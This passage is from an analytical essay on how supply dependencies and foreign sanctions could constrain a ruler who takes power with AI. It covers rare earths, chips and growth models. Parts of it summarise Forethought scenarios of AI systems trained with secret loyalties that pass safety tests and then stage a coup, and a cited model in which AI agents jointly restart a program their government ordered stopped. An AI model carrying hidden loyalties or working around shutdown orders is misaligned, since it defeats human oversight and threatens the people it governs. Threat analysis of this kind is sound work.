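China has the strongest position in the parts that robots need. Most robots have an electric motor in each joint, and the lightest powerful motors use rare-earth magnets. China refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths and makes a similar share of these magnets, along with more than three-quarters of lithium-ion battery cells. According to Rhodium Group, China's hold on raw materials, magnets and batteries is strong enough to "short circuit" manufacturing by the United States and its partners, including production of industrial robots and humanoids.

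China used this power in April 2025, when it began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them during a trade dispute with the United States. Its magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week. Exports recovered over the summer as China granted more licences. In October it announced much broader controls, then suspended them for a year as part of a truce.

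A shortage of magnets stopped some car factories within about two months, faster than most sanctions in the historical cases did noticeable damage to industry. But it did not stop existing machines from working. A robot's magnets can last for decades, while its batteries, bearings and gears wear out much sooner. A ruler with a large robot army could take parts from some robots to repair others, and the army would shrink gradually.

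Engineers can also build motors without rare earths, though such motors are usually heavier or less efficient. These drawbacks matter more in a walking robot than in a fixed factory arm. The United States mines rare earths and is expanding its own magnet production, so AI might help most by speeding up the design of new motors and refining processes.

### Who could keep an AI workforce running

Nobody knows how many chips an AI workforce would need, but a rough example helps to compare countries. If a ruler needs one million H100-equivalents running all the time, and a fifth of them wear out each year, the ruler has to replace 200,000 a year.

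In China, Huawei makes 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM in 2026, each with about half the power of an H100, for a total of about 120,000 H100-equivalents. Chips with slower memory would probably supply the other 80,000 that this ruler would need. By 2028 Epoch AI expects Chinese HBM alone to support nearly a million H100-equivalents a year, about five times the ruler's need. These figures assume that SMIC can keep its foreign machines working, which is uncertain under a complete embargo.

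A ruler in the United States would start with far more chips but would find it harder to replace them. If the country had 20 million H100-equivalents, which is less than Nvidia's output for 2026, and equal numbers wore out each year for five years, 2 million would still be working after four and a half years. The regime could take a million of those, at the expense of every other user. It could also seize the chip factories in Arizona, but they would still need Dutch parts and Japanese chemicals. Without these, the factories might be of as little use to the regime as the central bank's branches were to Laurent Gbagbo.

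Rhodium Group judges that China is the only country with a credible path to a high degree of self-sufficiency in all the technology AI depends on, from raw materials to devices, and that American strength comes from cooperation with allies. Epoch AI, however, finds that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in the supply of chips. These findings can both be right, because Chinese industry uses many imported chips today but China has more of the mines, factories and engineers it would need to replace them over a decade or so. An embargo would therefore probably hurt China more than the United States in its first year, but less in its tenth.

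Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands each make something the others can't do without, but none could produce an AI chip alone. A usurper in one of them would have a strong bargaining position but would still depend heavily on foreign supply.

China's experience is a poor guide for most other countries. It had Huawei, a stockpile of chips and a market so valuable that Nvidia designed special chips for it. The United States also tightened its controls in stages and announced many of them in advance, so Chinese companies had time to prepare. The controls were meant to slow China's progress in AI, and the results show how far Chinese models and chips have fallen behind, not whether the government's hold on power has weakened.

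A smaller state would lack China's advantages as a producer. According to Poleg's tally of Epoch AI's data, the United States and China account for nearly all the computing power used to train leading models, so a ruler elsewhere would depend on one of them for models and chips. But such a ruler might need much less computing power. Policing a country of a few million people might take 20,000 H100-equivalents, about 3% of what smugglers have probably brought into China. A friendly government could supply that many in a few cargo flights.

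## Scenario studies of AI-assisted seizures of power

Nobody has yet seized a country with AI systems that could replace its soldiers and officials. Researchers study this possibility with scenarios and simple models, which show only what would follow if certain assumptions were true. Most of this work comes from Forethought or people close to it, so agreement between the studies is weak evidence that they are right.

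In their Forethought report on AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar write mostly about how someone might take power and how to prevent it, and pay little attention to sanctions or recognition. Other countries appear mainly as possible overseers and as military rivals, whose competition could rush a government into automating its army. Ideally, they would have allied nations help oversee any single national AI project. They also suggest that if AI for political and military strategy is too dangerous to release, foreign governments should be among those with access to it. Both measures would have to be in place before a coup.

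### How an AI-enabled coup might begin

Forethought describes three dangers. A head of state might fill the army and civil service with AI systems that obey one person. The head of an AI company might train systems with a secret loyalty. These systems would pass safety tests, then stage a coup once the army was using them. Or a few people might have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, hacking or planning.

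In one fictional scenario, set in 2030, Nathan Reeves runs the US government's only advanced AI project. He replaces his researchers with AI systems loyal to him and has them hide the same loyalty in every later system. Eventually he orders combat robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state. A plotter would not need the whole army to seize power. The report lists coups that succeeded with 60 soldiers in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and with ten in Ghana in 1981.

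Foreign governments could refuse to deal with Reeves from the first day, because he would have no claim to the presidency. They would find it harder to respond to another scenario, in which a popular president replaces officials with AI that puts presidential orders first. Some officials resign, but the courts allow the change. This president would already have the country's embassies, bank accounts and seat at the United Nations, so other states would have to withdraw recognition, and they might never agree on when the government became illegitimate.

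If AI systems were secretly loyal to a plotter, foreign governments could have even less to respond to. The plotter could keep the elected president in office and give orders through him, as Noriega did with Panama's civilian presidents. Foreign ministries would not know that power had changed hands or whom to sanction.

### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

The leaders of a coup in the leading AI country might go on to control the rest of the world. Davidson explores an economic way this could happen in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he calls speculative and tentative.

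Countries that grow at the same steady rate keep the same shares of world output. But if AI and robots could do all the work that people do, a country could turn its output into more workers, who would produce more output. A bigger economy would then grow faster than a smaller one. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *k* × *Y*₀ × *t*),

where *Y*₀ is a country's output at the start, *t* is the number of years since then, and *k* is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times the country's output.

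Suppose one country produces 60 units, the rest of the world produces 40, and *k* is 0.005. The country initially grows at 30% a year and the rest at 20%. After two years the country produces 150 units and the rest 67, so its share has risen from 60% to 69%. After three years the country produces 600 and the rest 100, which gives it an 86% share. Four months later the equation gives infinite output for the country, so it can describe only the early part of such a boom.

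Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world, because countries that trade grow like a single large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, and the other three-quarters could outgrow it by trading among themselves. A country would therefore need more than half of world output before it could outgrow the rest.

Davidson thinks AI could take the United States past that point. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. But Britain imported cotton and sold cloth worldwide while it industrialised, so its rise is poor evidence that a country could do the same while other countries refused to trade with it.

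He accepts that no country is self-sufficient, and that Americans cut off from ASML would have to rediscover how to make its lithography machines. In his example, a sudden end to trade reduces every country's output to a third, so the United States keeps its majority. This result depends on every country losing the same share of its output. If the country that produced 60 units lost two-thirds of its output, and the others lost only a third because they still traded among themselves, it would produce 20 units and the others about 27. Its share would fall to 43%, and the others could outgrow it.

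Davidson thinks a leading country would more likely reduce its trade gradually or use its strong position to get a good deal. Someone who had just seized power might not have that choice, because other governments could stop trading first.

An economy that has lost two-thirds of its output would take 55 years to recover at 2% annual growth, a little over four years at 30%, and about 19 months if output doubled every year. Davidson's confidence that a country would accept the loss therefore depends on his expectation of extremely fast growth.

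Davidson's main reason for doubt is that foreign companies could copy the leading country's technology by taking apart its robots or distilling its AI models. To prevent this, the country's government would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales abroad, which voters and businesses would probably resist. A small group that had staged a coup could ignore this resistance, and he considers such a group one of the more likely reasons for a country to try to outgrow the rest.

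A foreign boycott of the ruler's products would help the ruler keep others from copying them, because people cannot copy goods they never receive. Foreign governments could avoid this problem by refusing to sell the ruler machines and parts while still buying a few of the ruler's products to study, though these purchases would give the ruler some income.

American policy currently encourages technology exports, which the White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) describes as a way to establish American dominance. Exports give foreigners more to copy but also make them depend on American suppliers.

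### Speed of growth

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that once AI can do researchers' work, a century of technological progress would probably take less than ten years. They estimate that the computing power used to train leading models grows about 4.5-fold a year. Better training methods cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, and improvements made after the main training add roughly another factor of three. Together, these gains multiply to about fortyfold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5%.

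More research produces technology faster in some fields than in others. The two authors expect slower progress where experiments are slow or expensive, as they are in much of the work on jet engines and chip factories. A ruler under embargo might get better software within weeks but still wait years for a machine tool.

Growth on the scale Davidson envisions would also be unprecedented. Income per person in the most advanced economies has risen by about 2% a year since 1900, according to his earlier report for Coefficient Giving, *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*. He argued there that AI could plausibly push world output growth above 30% a year this century.

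Fast technological progress would be a problem for a coalition too. The UN Security Council took 13 months to make any sanctions on Rhodesia binding. If technology advanced ten times faster than it does now, a ruler would gain almost eleven years' worth of progress in that time. Governments that wanted to refuse such a ruler essential goods would need to agree on which goods to withhold before the coup.

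### The size of the lead

How much a lead of a few months is worth depends on the speed of progress. When Davidson posted his essay on the forum LessWrong as *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one of the writers of AI 2027, a forecast of extremely rapid AI progress, replied that he was too worried about other countries copying the leader's technology. If AI made a country's technology advance a hundred times faster than normal, foreign engineers would still need months to take apart a new product and learn how to make it, and by then it would be obsolete.

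Davidson answered that the foreigners would have AI to help them copy. The other writer agreed that this would speed them up, but pointed out that their AI would be older and much weaker. Davidson accepted that, in a scenario as fast as AI 2027, a six-month lead might be like having a thousand times more researchers, each thinking four times faster. He still thought other countries could catch up if AI software began improving more slowly while there were still years of factory building left to do.

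The AI 2027 writer believed that even a country as small as Israel could outgrow the rest of the world from a six-month lead, unless other countries attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. He thought even an embargo might fail. In his example, Israel exports software, medicines and entertainment to pay for huge quantities of minerals for its robot factories. Foreign governments could interrupt this by refusing to sell the minerals. The most confident forecast in the debate therefore describes a leading country that others still trade with.

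The two also disagreed about companies such as ASML and TSMC. Davidson thought ASML could wait six months and work with the second-best AI developer, so the leading developer would have to offer it a large share of the profits. The other writer replied that the leading developer could buy ASML, hire away its staff, pay its suppliers to switch customers, or steal its data. After a coup, the Dutch government could forbid the purchase, and sanctions could make the payments illegal. Theft would remain possible, but a factory needs machines and experienced people as well as data, as Sasol's troubled first years showed.

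### How quickly robots could build robots

A ruler's ability to do without foreign suppliers also depends on how fast factories and robots can multiply. In an appendix to his essay, Davidson asks whether a single company could overtake the rest of the world in physical capital, such as factories, machines and buildings. He puts the rest of the world's capital at $400 trillion. A company that started with $1 trillion would need to double its capital every month for nine months, which would give it $512 trillion. He would bet against this because he expects that, soon after AI can do all human work, capital will double about once a year. At that rate, the company would have $1.7 trillion after nine months. He later added that he had come to find faster doubling more plausible.

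Doubling once a year would still greatly strengthen a ruler's position. An army of 100,000 robots would grow to 800,000 in three years if the country could make every part. If smuggled motors and chips were enough for only 100,000 new robots a year, it would reach only 400,000 in that time, before subtracting robots that wore out. The robots available in late 2026 are far from able to build their own successors, so a ruler who seized power soon would start with human workers and foreign parts.

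### What AI would change about foreign pressure

Foreign pressure can affect a ruler by making goods scarce, leaving supporters unpaid, prompting insiders to defect and angering citizens. Fear of these consequences can also deter a coup in the first place. AI would weaken most of these effects, even if the country still imported as much as before.

The pressure from shortages of goods would change least. AI might find substitutes, but promises of later payment and appeals to loyalty, which might keep unpaid people working, cannot keep a machine running without the parts it needs.

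A shortage of money would matter less to a ruler who replaced people with machines, but only if the machines cost less than the people. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, and that mass production could bring this below $1. Running a robot for 1,800 hours, about what an American worker puts in each year, would cost $32,400 at $18 an hour and $1,800 at $1 an hour. A government that pays soldiers $5,000 a year would save nothing until robots cost less than about $2.80 an hour, even if the robots were as good as the soldiers.

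A government can pay soldiers in money it prints, but foreign robot manufacturers want dollars. For some years, replacing soldiers with imported robots could therefore make a poor country's ruler more vulnerable to a freeze on foreign reserves.

With AI, fewer people would be in a position to defect, but imported AI would bring a new risk. Forethought warns that foreign adversaries could plant secret loyalties in a country's AI systems, and that these may be very hard to detect. A ruler who bought an army's software abroad could never rule out that it would obey the seller. Even suppliers who planted no secret loyalties might follow Forethought's advice and train their models to refuse to help with a coup.

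Public anger would constrain a ruler much less if AI could identify organisers and robots could do strikers' jobs. Surveillance will probably come first, because it needs cameras and software, while replacing the staff of a power station needs capable robots. Until then, a ruler could know a great deal about a strike at a power station and still be unable to keep it running.

AI would weaken deterrence by improving a plotter's chances of success. Forethought thinks many plotters might be opportunists who would act only if they came across a way to take power, so a foreign threat might still make some of them hesitate. An AI adviser could also strengthen deterrence by forecasting an embargo's effects more accurately than a plotter's flatterers would.

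AI cannot recognise a government, release gold held in a foreign vault or force a supplier to sell. A ruler could use it to influence the people who make these decisions, by offering foreign governments new medicines or access to better models. The ruler could also run propaganda in other countries or threaten to shut down their hospitals and power grids. Hacking would probably be more useful for such threats than for stealing reserves, because a central bank that noticed a fraudulent transfer could refuse to honour it.

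These methods could also backfire. Proof that a ruler had attacked one country's power grid would give other countries a reason to withhold supplies they might otherwise have sold.

### A small importer, a resource exporter and the United States

A ruler in a small state that imports its fuel, medicines and machinery would be the easiest to hurt with sanctions. If every supplier refused to sell, the country could run short of fuel within weeks, and even the best AI system would be no help without electricity. But one friendly country could meet the small state's needs, and it would then have great power over the ruler. It could demand military bases or mines, or replace the ruler.

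Such a state might also have less to offer over time. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth* notes that income per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about one twenty-fifth today. If AI made the leading economies grow much faster and the small state did not keep up, its market would matter less to foreign companies, and a rich patron could support the small state's ruler with a smaller share of its own income.

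If the ruler's AI ran in a data centre abroad, the host government could order it shut down, but the order might not be enough. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) describes a small model in which five AI agents manage a government's computing and the government orders one program to stop. No single agent can restart the program, but 10 of the 31 possible groups of agents can, because one agent may be allowed to make a backup copy and another to start it. The paper reports no experiment and makes no claim about politics, but its result suggests that a host government should be able to cut the power or network connection without relying on AI agents.

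Someone who took over a country that exports a lot of oil, gas or metals would have a steady income and customers with a reason to keep buying. Suppose the country normally exports $100 billion of oil. Even if buyers demanded a 20% discount and payment costs took 5% of the rest, it would earn $76 billion. If the ruler's security forces and essential industries needed imports that normally cost $10 billion, the country could pay for them even at twice the usual prices.

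AI could help this ruler most by running wells, mines and ports with few workers, which would remove the danger of an oil strike like the one that helped bring down the Shah of Iran in 1979. The country would still need foreign chips and drilling equipment. To stop the ruler from buying them, the coalition would have to include the country's largest oil customers as well as the companies that make the equipment. An AI boom that raised demand for energy and copper would make those customers more reluctant to join.

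A ruler who seized power in the United States would control the main reserve currency and a nuclear arsenal that could deter an invasion. But other governments could refuse to accept dollars, and the ruler could not make a Taiwanese or Dutch company take newly created ones. The United States pays for part of its imports by selling bonds and shares to foreigners. If foreigners stopped lending and investing, Americans would have to import less or export more. A collapse of the dollar would also destroy much of the foreigners' savings, so they would probably restrict supplies of chips and machinery first.

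Those restrictions would act slowly. They would work best if China, which supplies magnets and batteries, cooperated with the American allies that make chips, although these governments distrust one another. If either side kept selling, the ruler would have much longer to replace what the other withheld.

### Holding one country or dominating the others

An advocate of foreign pressure could argue that an AI-enabled ruler would face a stronger coalition than any past regime. A ruler who might outgrow the rest of the world would threaten every supplier, whereas Rhodesia's neighbours had little reason to fear that it would dominate them. On this view, AI also concentrates a ruler's needs in the goods that foreigners can most easily withhold, because some essential goods have few enough suppliers for them to agree to withhold them.

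A sceptic could answer that the ruler does not need new chips or robots for several years, and by then much could have changed. The first supplier to sell to the ruler anyway would earn enormous profits and perhaps the ruler's protection. The ruler would have no unpaid garrison that might mutiny while the allies negotiated. If the ruler's economy doubled every year, it would be eight times larger after three years, and the ruler's threats would start to work even if they had once seemed empty.

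Both arguments are plausible, but they largely concern rulers with different aims. A ruler who wants to stay in power in one country has to keep enough machines working, and can do so for years by stockpiling, smuggling, and taking equipment from civilians. Outgrowing the rest of the world means adding machines faster than everyone else combined, which takes enormous quantities of inputs. An embargo that let through a tenth of normal supplies could stop that expansion while leaving the ruler secure at home. Refusing to supply such a ruler is therefore more likely to protect other countries from domination than to free the ruler's own people.

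In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse propose that democratic countries spread data centres and the essential parts of chip production among themselves, so that no one who seized a single country would control the whole supply. The arrangement would also expose legitimate governments to pressure from the other countries, which many governments are currently trying to avoid by bringing chip production home.

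### Measuring a ruler's dependence

An assessor could judge how exposed a particular ruler would be by listing everything that the regime needs from abroad. For each item, the assessor would record how much the country has in stock, what could replace it, how long it would take to produce at home, and which governments could withhold it. If the country has a stock *S*, uses *u* a year and needs *T* years to start its own production, the gap without supplies is

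*T* − *S* / *u*.

A negative result means that the stock would last until the new factory opened.

Batteries for a robot army are a good example because most of the world's supply comes from China. The battery sizes here are typical, but the other quantities are invented.

| What the assessor records | Entry for batteries |
|---|---|
| What the ruler needs | Packs of 2 kilowatt-hours for 100,000 robots; each lasts three years |
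| Yearly use | About 33,000 packs |
| Stock at home | 50,000 packs |
| Time to start production at home | Three years |
| Who could withhold it | China, with Japan and South Korea as the main alternative suppliers |
| Gap without supplies | One and a half years |
| Substitutes | Cells from electric cars, at about 60 kilowatt-hours a car |

The stock would last for a year and a half. If nothing replaced it, half of the robots would have no working battery by the time the factory opened. Based on that alone, an assessor would call batteries a serious weakness.

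But the missing 50,000 packs contain only 100,000 kilowatt-hours of cells, about as much as 1,700 electric cars. If half the cells were too worn or the wrong shape, the ruler would need 3,300 cars. The government of a rich country could seize that many in a day, though its technicians would need time to take the batteries apart and rebuild them. This would close the gap, so an embargo on batteries would mostly harm car buyers.

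The result would be different in a poor country with few electric cars, for a part with no civilian use, or if fighting meant the robots needed new batteries every few months. An assessor should therefore repeat the calculation for a quiet year and for a war, and check the substitutes most carefully, because an error there can determine whether a part appears to be a weakness.

Dependencies can also affect one another. A domestic battery factory might need Japanese machinery, and if Japan refused to sell it, the three years given in the table would be too short. The table would need a separate row for the machinery, and Japan might have more influence over the ruler than its small share of the battery market suggests.
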